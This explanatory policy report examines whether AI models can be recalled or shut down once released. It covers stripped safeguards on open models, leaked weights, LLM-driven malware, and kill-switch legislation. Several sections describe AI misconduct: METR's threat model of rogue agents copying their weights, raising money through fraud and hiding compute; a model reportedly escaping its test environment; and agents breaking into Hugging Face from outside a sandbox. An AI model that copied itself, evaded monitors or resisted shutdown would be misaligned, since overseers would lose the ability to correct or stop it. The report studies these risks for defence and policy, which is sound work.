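A model that seemed harmless when its developer published it can become more dangerous later, as people find better ways to train it. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers took an open model that Alibaba had published the previous year and made it much better at competition mathematics by training it further on only 1,000 worked examples. Somebody could use a new training method to bring out a harmful skill in the same way, long after the developer had finished its safety tests.

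### Removing a published model's safeguards

Many open models refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. In May 2026 the Financial Times tested how easily this protection could be removed. Its journalists stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' republication of the report. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison.

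The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. The model answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded building and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The test showed that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were accurate or would help an attacker more than a library would. The same results would be much more worrying from a more capable model.

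The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the download count is not a count of users. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release. If that is right, Google would have had to find a fault and withdraw the model within that time to prevent an altered version from existing.

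Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also point out that a user can easily disable any filter that runs alongside an open model. Anthropic could rely on such a filter for Fable 5 because customers did not control the servers it ran on.

Google told the newspaper that the removal of safeguards is a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its models for safety before launch. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an altered model has less to reveal. Both measures come before release. After release, a developer that discovers a dangerous skill can't fix it by training the model to refuse, because an attacker can undo that training or keep the old file.

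### Three withdrawals and what they left available

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent. Meta filed takedown requests against sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The requests removed some of the easiest ways to get the files, but the BitTorrent copies remained. By March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published free software that could run a compressed LLaMA model on a laptop.

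Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took them down about a day later, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Others had already downloaded the files and soon reposted them on Hugging Face, and companies that host open models offered WizardLM-2 to their customers. The license allowed all of this, so Microsoft had little basis for claiming that the model had been stolen.

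In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, saying that the site was for developers and that other people had been using it to ask factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights. The removal probably kept some casual users from reading false claims, but it could not have stopped someone who wanted to generate them.

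Copies of both LLaMA and WizardLM-2 remained available after their makers tried to withdraw them, even though WizardLM-2 had been up for only a day. But nobody thought that either model was about to cause a disaster. If a developer announced that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, websites would probably act faster, governments would get involved, and many people would delete their copies voluntarily. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how many copies would survive an all-out effort to remove them, but good evidence that some would, because one person who has kept the file and wants to share it is enough.

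### Stolen weights and models that copy themselves

If someone steals a closed model's weights, its developer is in much the same position as one that released them openly. The stolen copy lacks any monitoring and filtering that the developer ran separately from the model, so it may be more dangerous than the version customers used.

A developer whose weights are stolen has a few advantages over one that publishes them. The thief has no legal right to the files, so websites have a clear reason to remove them. A government that stole the weights might keep them to itself, so there could be very few copies. If police find the thief early enough, they may be able to recover every copy. But the developer can never be sure they have, and if the thief posts the files publicly, the developer faces the same problem Meta did in 2023.

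A rogue model could also copy its own weights to an outside machine if it had access to the files, a connection that could carry them and a computer to run them on. Because the files are large, the developer can slow the transfer considerably by limiting outgoing traffic. A file of 1.05 terabytes takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, but almost ten days at 10 megabits per second, which gives staff much longer to notice. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic to protect its weights.

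Once an outside copy is running, it makes little difference to defenders whether a person or the model itself put it there. They have to find the machine and get someone to turn it off, or prevent the copy from doing harm.

### What model hubs can do

Most people look for open models on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face. A hub can delete a model, hide it from search results or suspend the person who posted it. Partnership on AI points out that these sanctions depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them. The hub usually can't see what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

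Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks governments should make more use of hubs. His *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) argues against banning open models in general but supports banning any that fail a safety assessment. In his view, people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of those. He compares the result to the trade in stolen credit cards, which still exists but is avoided by ordinary companies and users.

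Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. Peng says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

MacCarthy is right that making a model harder to find has some value, because many people who might misuse it on impulse won't search obscure websites for it. Peng's objection matters more for determined attackers, and MacCarthy's claim that they would need a hub or a large cloud company is too strong. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and people can run smaller models on their own computers. MacCarthy thinks the main difficulty is facilities and users outside US jurisdiction, and he proposes addressing it by cooperating with other countries, especially China. That could keep a banned model off large foreign hubs and hosts,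 but it wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Many people use open models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. This is easier than buying hardware. The company can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, much as a developer can with a closed model. Two pieces of malicious software from 2025 show how much this control matters.

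In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to government officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. LameHug got some of its commands from an open model in Alibaba's Qwen family. It sent the model written requests through Hugging Face's online service, and the model returned commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer.

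To use the service, LameHug needed access keys, and its makers had built many of them into the program. Canceling one key would not have been enough, but anyone who got hold of the program could extract the full list. If defenders canceled all the keys, or the service stopped answering requests for that model, LameHug could get no new commands. Alibaba had published the weights, so the attackers could have run the model themselves. They relied on a hosted copy instead, which gave defenders a way to stop LameHug.

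PromptLock had no such keys. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running through a free program called Ollama, to write scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. The security company ESET discovered it in August 2025 and initially described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment). Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment.

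OpenAI could not have cut PromptLock off, because the requests never went to OpenAI or to any other company that could have refused them. But the model takes up almost 14 gigabytes, so downloading and running it on an office computer could attract attention. ESET noted that an attacker could instead run the model on another server and have the malware connect to that. Defenders could then block the server's address, and police could try to seize the machine. The attacker could move the model to a new server, but would have to do so after each block or seizure.

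### How much hardware a copy needs

Whether an attacker can run a model privately depends largely on its size. The weights have to fit in a computer's memory for it to run at a useful speed, and the amount they need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion weights, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1.128 terabytes of memory, so the weights fill about 93% of it. That leaves 78 gigabytes for everything else, including the text the model is working on. A model with 20 billion weights at 4 bits each needs only about 10 gigabytes.

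| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 16 | 2,100 GB | 15 |
| 1.05 trillion | 8 | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| 1.05 trillion | 4 | 525 GB | 4 |
| 20 billion | 16 | 40 GB | 1 |
| 20 billion | 4 | 10 GB | 1, or a good home computer |

Real files can be somewhat larger than this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion weights. OpenAI compressed about 19.1 billion of them to 4.25 bits each, which comes to 10.2 gigabytes. If the other 1.8 billion take up 16 bits each, they add 3.6 gigabytes. The total of 13.8 gigabytes matches the size of the published file. OpenAI states that the model can run on a system with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

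The largest models are much harder to run in secret. Few individuals own a server with eight data-center chips, so most people would have to rent one, and the rental company could cut them off. MacCarthy's claim about cloud companies is much closer to the truth for models this large.

Compression weakens this protection. Rounding the trillion-weight model's weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the number of chips it needs, although it may make the answers worse. The larger gpt-oss model, which has 116.8 billion weights, would need at least three 80-gigabyte chips at 16 bits per weight. OpenAI compressed it to fit on one and designed it to use only 5.1 billion weights at each step of generating text. All the weights still have to be stored, but each step takes far less calculation, so a less powerful machine can run the model at a tolerable speed.

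Hardware is improving as well. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. An attacker could also keep part of a model in ordinary memory or on a disk and wait longer for each answer. A model that only a data center could run at release may therefore run on a much cheaper machine a few years later, and the developer can't withdraw it.

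Limits on hardware are more useful against attackers who need to run a model at large scale. Someone who wants instructions for a single weapon may need only a few hours on one rented server, and could finish before anyone noticed. Running thousands of agents to break into companies around the clock takes far more computing power for much longer.

### Cloud accounts and seized servers

A company that rents out computers knows who pays, which machines each customer uses and how much data goes in and out, though it doesn't normally know which model a customer is running. Victims of an attack can also report the IP addresses it came from. If the company decides that an account is being used for an attack, it can shut off the machines without the customer's cooperation.

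The attacker may then open another account under a false name or move to a less careful provider. Stricter identity checks make this slower and more expensive. Honest customers who run the same open model for research should usually be able to keep using it, so the provider has to act on what an account is doing rather than just search for the model's name.

When the provider won't help, police can seize the servers. This works on any model, but police have to know where the machines are and have the legal power to take them. In February 2024, police from ten countries took down 34 servers belonging to LockBit, a major ransomware group. The operation damaged the group badly and gave investigators a great deal of evidence, but within a week LockBit had a new website running from backups. A group that runs an AI model could similarly keep a spare copy of the weights on a cheap disk.

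Account bans and seizures can stop a particular attack, sometimes permanently if the attackers are arrested. But they don't take the model out of use, and defenders would have to separately find any other group with a copy of the weights.

### Repairing what an attacker would target

Defenders can also prepare for copies they will never find. If a published model turns out to be good at exploiting a flaw in a common email program, the program's maker can fix the flaw and customers can install the update without knowing who has the model. The fix also protects against human hackers and other models that can find the same flaw.

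If the developer discovers the problem first, it can give defenders a head start by telling the makers of the vulnerable software what the model can exploit before announcing it to everyone else. The developer of a hosted model would have more time to do this because it would shut off access first. When the model is open, attackers may already be working on the same flaw, so the developer has to weigh quietly warning a few companies against telling every organization that could protect itself.

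*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* takes this idea much further. It argues that if defenders could reliably stop even a superintelligent AI when it tried to do harm, open models would no longer threaten human survival, whatever their owners wanted. That condition is very hard to meet, because many organizations take months to install updates, some industrial equipment can't easily be updated, and an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password doesn't need a software flaw.

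### METR's analysis of rogue replication

Everything becomes harder if the model itself is trying to stay in operation. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) considered whether AI agents could support themselves and multiply without any human controlling them. The scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent gets out of human control. Its weights may be public, or somebody may have stolen them, or the agent may have copied them itself.
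2. The agent makes money. METR estimated that agents could take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments.
3. It uses the money to get more hardware. It could hide behind shell companies to rent or buy data-center chips, or it could buy ordinary gaming cards, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.
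4. It spreads its copies over many hidden groups of machines, so that no single raid can stop them all.

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication by sufficiently capable AI agents. It concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down agents that hid themselves well. But METR did not prioritize the scenario. It decided against a specific test threshold for rogue replication and focused on broader abilities, such as how well a model adapts and works on its own.

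The analysis is two years old, and its estimates describe the fraud and hardware markets of 2024. Its most important assumption was that the agents could run a criminal business competently, which no model could do at the time. Since then, agents have become much better at working together and breaking into systems, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. But those agents depended on OpenAI's servers throughout, so the attack is not an example of a model surviving on its own.

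Open models can misbehave in similar ways. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who reported in 2026 that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from its test environment. The model did not break into anyone else's systems. Testers who stop such a run stop only their own copy, and other people can still give the model a chance to escape with nobody monitoring it.

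### RAND's assessment of last-resort measures

If rogue copies had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures it would never use against an ordinary criminal. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and on its own. Vermeer assumes an AI so dangerous that it threatens the government's survival or humanity as a whole.

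One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would create a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would therefore take about 150 explosions. They would also have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

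Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding can reduce the strength of the pulse tenfold, and data centers may be well shielded. The attack would probably badly damage the power grid, which people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

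- The government could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names like a company's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could store the numbers it needed and do without the names.
- It could make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic across the internet. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes through systems it controlled.
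- It could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with important groups of cables, could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and many private connections, so some traffic would get through.

None of these would turn off a copy that was already running. Governments would still have to find and remove every running copy, and organize that work without the internet.

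Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the AI. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the AI's copies and delete them. Such programs would be more selective than a nuclear explosion, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on planning and prevention. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, because they lack global reach, so his pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread widely. If a rogue agent is running in two known buildings, switching off the machines is still a sensible response, as it is in the Brown white paper.

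In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that researchers still did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade kill switches.

### Defenders can use the same models

People who defend computer systems can download open models too. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its software or patient records to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines to look for security flaws. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 also let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones.

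Defenders can also rely on an open model staying available. The organizations using Mythos 5 for defensive security work lost access when Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026. Nobody could have taken an open model away from them in this way. An attempt to recall one might hurt defenders more than attackers, because a hospital or bank would obey the order and a criminal group would not.

GitHub made a similar argument in May 2026, when the Financial Times asked about the software that removes safeguards. It said it prohibits material that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and brings a net benefit to the security community. That may be true of many hacking tools, which defenders use to test their own systems. The argument is weaker for software that people have used to make thousands of models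 that will answer almost anything, although some researchers need such models to study what a system can do without its safeguards.

How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can act on what they learn from a model. If an open model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker may be able to fix it within days, but an attacker with the same model needs to find only one hospital that hasn't installed the update. Well-funded organizations will defend themselves better than small ones. Defenders are at a much greater disadvantage against biological weapons. A model might help an attacker design a virus in the same week that it helps a laboratory design a vaccine, but the laboratory then has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to millions of people.

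## Laws that require a shutdown capability

US law does not require AI developers to be able to shut down their own models. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had to use export controls. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the June episode, in which it complained that officials had to "awkwardly use an export law". But Lieu must have started work on the bill before the attack became public, because the draft he posted, US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

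### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A company covered by the bill would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that it or the government considers risky, and shut the model down. It would also have to report any incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The draft doesn't define "shut down", which becomes a problem once other people have copies of the model.

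The department would act through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, and would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. It would have to consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These are much like the measures O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Lieu's office says developers would have to be able to throttle their models, but the draft only requires the department to consider mandating this, so the final rules could leave it out.

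The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
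- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second trigger requires actual harm, so the department could act against a model that was evading its monitors before it caused any. But incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The government could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents left their sandbox, since the draft defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define.

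The June jailbreak fits the bill's triggers even less well, because a jailbreak is hard to describe as the model pursuing its own goal, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. The bill might therefore not have authorized an order in either case its sponsors cite.

The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance through audits or inspections. The preservation rule would keep a company from destroying the model in response to an order.

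A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review it. The draft sets no expiry date for an order.

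Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the model, the minimum for the bill to apply, would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days. The penalties are for breaking the shutdown and reporting rules. The draft does not make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue* (2026) says the bill does.

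### Which release modes the bill would reach

The bill covers only models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a model or a system that includes it, offers the model to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

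| Company | Would the bill apply? | What the company could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to a model it runs | Yes, if it earns enough | Every copy it runs |
| Only publishes weights | Probably not | Its own copies |
| Hosts a model and publishes the weights | Yes, if it earns enough | Its hosted service, but not downloaded copies |
| Runs a copy for its own staff | No | Its own copy |

A company that only publishes weights might run the model in its own offices but doesn't sell access to it. The government could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, but even then, few companies would earn $500 million from a model they give away.

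If a company both hosts a model and publishes its weights, the bill could apply because of the hosted service, but it is unclear which copies of the model the company would have to be able to shut down. The draft requires a company to be able to stop inference of a technology "of such covered entity", which suggests the service the company runs itself. But a published model is arguably still the company's technology when someone else runs it. No company could shut down all those copies, so requiring it would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model that a covered company also sells. Lieu's office doesn't present the bill as such a ban, so the requirement more likely covers only the hosted service.

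A bank that runs a copy only for its own staff would be exempt because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else, but the developer that supplied the copy could still be covered because of its API business. On the broader reading, that developer would need a remote off-switch in every installation, including those on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had treated the possibility of such a switch as a reason to ban Anthropic.

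The definition doesn't require a company to have trained the model it operates, so it could also cover a cloud platform. If Amazon earned enough from a model on Bedrock, Homeland Security might be able to send Amazon an order instead of going through the developer, as in June. The bill would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even though such a model can also break into another company's systems.

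The department could bring in publishers or exempt them when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and every year after that. One factor it must consider is how companies make weights available. If it brought publishers in, it could order a company to take down its own posting, but the downloaded copies would remain. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point described the practical difficulty in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

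### Control as the dividing line in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models, before starting training, to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, and also stopping the model and its derivatives if the developer controlled them.

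Wiener narrowed the clause from earlier drafts after supporters of open models objected that nobody could publish weights and also promise to shut down every copy. A law can reasonably fine a company for failing to use a shutdown capability it has. But if the law fines companies for lacking a capability that nobody can build, they can comply only by keeping the weights private. Legislators may want that result for some models, but they should then debate it openly as a limit on publication.

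A shutdown duty limited to what the developer controls covers less of a model's use once the developer gives the weights away. To address this before release, SB 1047 would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a catastrophe. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using if that customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

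Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to strict standards that ignored how and where a system was used. These objections were to the whole bill, so they don't show what he thought of its shutdown clause. SB 53, California's later law on frontier models, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to be able to shut down their models.

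### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows officials to demand a recall. Article 3 defines a recall as any measure aiming to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A withdrawal would therefore stop new downloads, while a recall would also cover copies already in use.

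Both definitions cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Article 93 applies the same terms to general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

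Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from these powers. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

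If the Commission demanded the recall of a model whose weights were already public, it could reasonably expect the developer to shut down its own hosted service, delete its postings, ask model hubs to remove copies, and tell known business users to stop using the model. The definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" a result, so a developer that took these steps would have a good argument that it had complied, even if many copies survived. The Commission or a court could still disagree about how much effort was enough.

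The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity, such as a hobbyist with a copy at home. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so it generally wouldn't make someone a provider.

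The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have publicly ordered the withdrawal or recall of any such model, so nobody has tested how a recall of open weights would work.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Another bill, US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to the European approach because it would apply to publishers as well as hosts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Office of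 Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no separate duty to maintain an off-switch.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Companies covered | Hosts that earn at least $500 million from the technology | Any developer that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
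| Models used only internally | Not covered | Covered |
| Length of an order | No expiry date | 45 days at most for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one, which Commerce can renew |
| Highest penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation, and up to 10 years in prison if willful |

The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model to include letting others copy it, so Commerce could order a developer to stop publishing weights. An order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That last group would probably include a cloud platform selling the model in partnership with its developer, and might include a hub hosting the developer's own page. A stranger who had already downloaded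 the weights and had no contact with the developer would probably not be bound, even if the order covered the stranger's version of the model.

Under the bill, an order would also have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the restrictions, and describe any repair that could remove the risk. Commerce would have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Anthropic complained that it received no specific details in June, and these rules would make it much harder for the government to issue an order without them.

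Developers would have less protection in the first few weeks. They could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Until Commerce issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A model taken offline by mistake could stay offline for 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified.

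In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, although an administration could try to justify one on other grounds. For now, the administration can still use export law. When the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, it reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

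### Where the US bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. US Congress records the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees the day it was introduced.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single objection can stop. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the attempt failed. The failure did not defeat the bill, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24, eight days after the attempt.

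The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and identifying who built them. These guidelines might help defenders find an agent running on someone else's machine, which an off-switch can't do.

These bills had little time to pass. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had only one week left before a break until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Senator Bernie Sanders already plans to do this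 with his much broader proposal to ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Who should decide to stop a model

Kennedy wants the companies to decide when to shut down a model. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said in October. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority to shut down a rogue model. Under his bill, the company would still operate the switch and could stop its own model without an order. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when the government wants a model stopped and its developer refuses.

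A developer can usually decide faster than the government and with better information, because it has the logs and the engineers. The Homeland Security secretary would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike, a suspicion that the June order had already raised. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

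A developer loses money when it stops a popular model, and the people the model harms may not be its customers. The government may also have intelligence that the company lacks. If only the company can decide, nobody can overrule a wrong decision. Kennedy's position does not solve that problem, so the case for some government power is strong, provided that officials have to give reasons and a court can review them quickly. The FRONTIER Act is better on reasons and expiry dates, while the Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court sooner.

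Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. People who support that requirement may still disagree about whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches for AI agents. But Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, told Politico that a switch is "not enough" and called for continuous automated monitoring. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that whoever can stop a model needs that monitoring.

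The bills also leave open what should happen when a developer wants to stop a model and the government wants to keep using it, as the Pentagon feared with Claude. A law could require the developer to warn the agency and let the agency decide. That would protect military operations from a developer's change of mind, but a faulty model would keep running if the agency wrongly chose to keep using it.

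## Choosing a release mode before the dangers are known

A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it cannot go back to being the only host. Developers usually have to choose a release mode before many people have used the model, when they know least about it.

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of putting off an irreversible choice until more is known. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights now or host the model for six months first. Publication would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, so waiting six months would forgo 6 units. There is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden danger that would do 1,000 units of harm if the weights were public, and six months of hosted use would have a 50% chance of revealing it. Waiting therefore prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units of expected harm. This is more than the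 6 units of lost benefit, so the developer should wait, even though the model is 98% likely to be safe.

If hosted use would reveal the danger only one time in five, waiting would prevent only 4 units of harm, and the developer should publish now. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in the meantime and the weights stay secret, which Stable Diffusion's did not.

### How much harm a recall can prevent

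Another invented example shows what a recall is worth once the harm has started. Suppose attackers use a model to do *h* units of harm a day. A stop takes effect *D* days after the first harmful act, but a share *r* of the harmful use continues on surviving copies. If nobody stopped the model, it would add to the harm for *H* days in all, until software makers had fixed the flaws it exploits or other models could do the same damage. The total is:

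harm = h[D + r(H − D)]

Let *h* be 1 and *H* be 120 days, and suppose the stop comes after 2 days. A hosted model with no surviving copies does 2 units of harm. If a tenth of the harmful use survives, perhaps because a few customers ignore the recall, the total is 2 + 0.1 × 118 = 13.8. If nine-tenths survives, as it might with open weights, the total is 108.2, close to the 120 units the model would do with no recall.

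| Days until the stop (*D*) | No use survives (*r* = 0) | A tenth survives (*r* = 0.1) | Nine-tenths survives (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13.8 | 108.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 39 | 111 |
| 110 | 110 | 111 | 119 |

Slow detection removes most of the advantage of hosting. If nobody notices the harm until day 110, even a perfect recall prevents only 10 units of it, and the hosted model does almost as much damage as the open one. OpenAI took nine days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so two days is an optimistic detection time for an unexpected attack.

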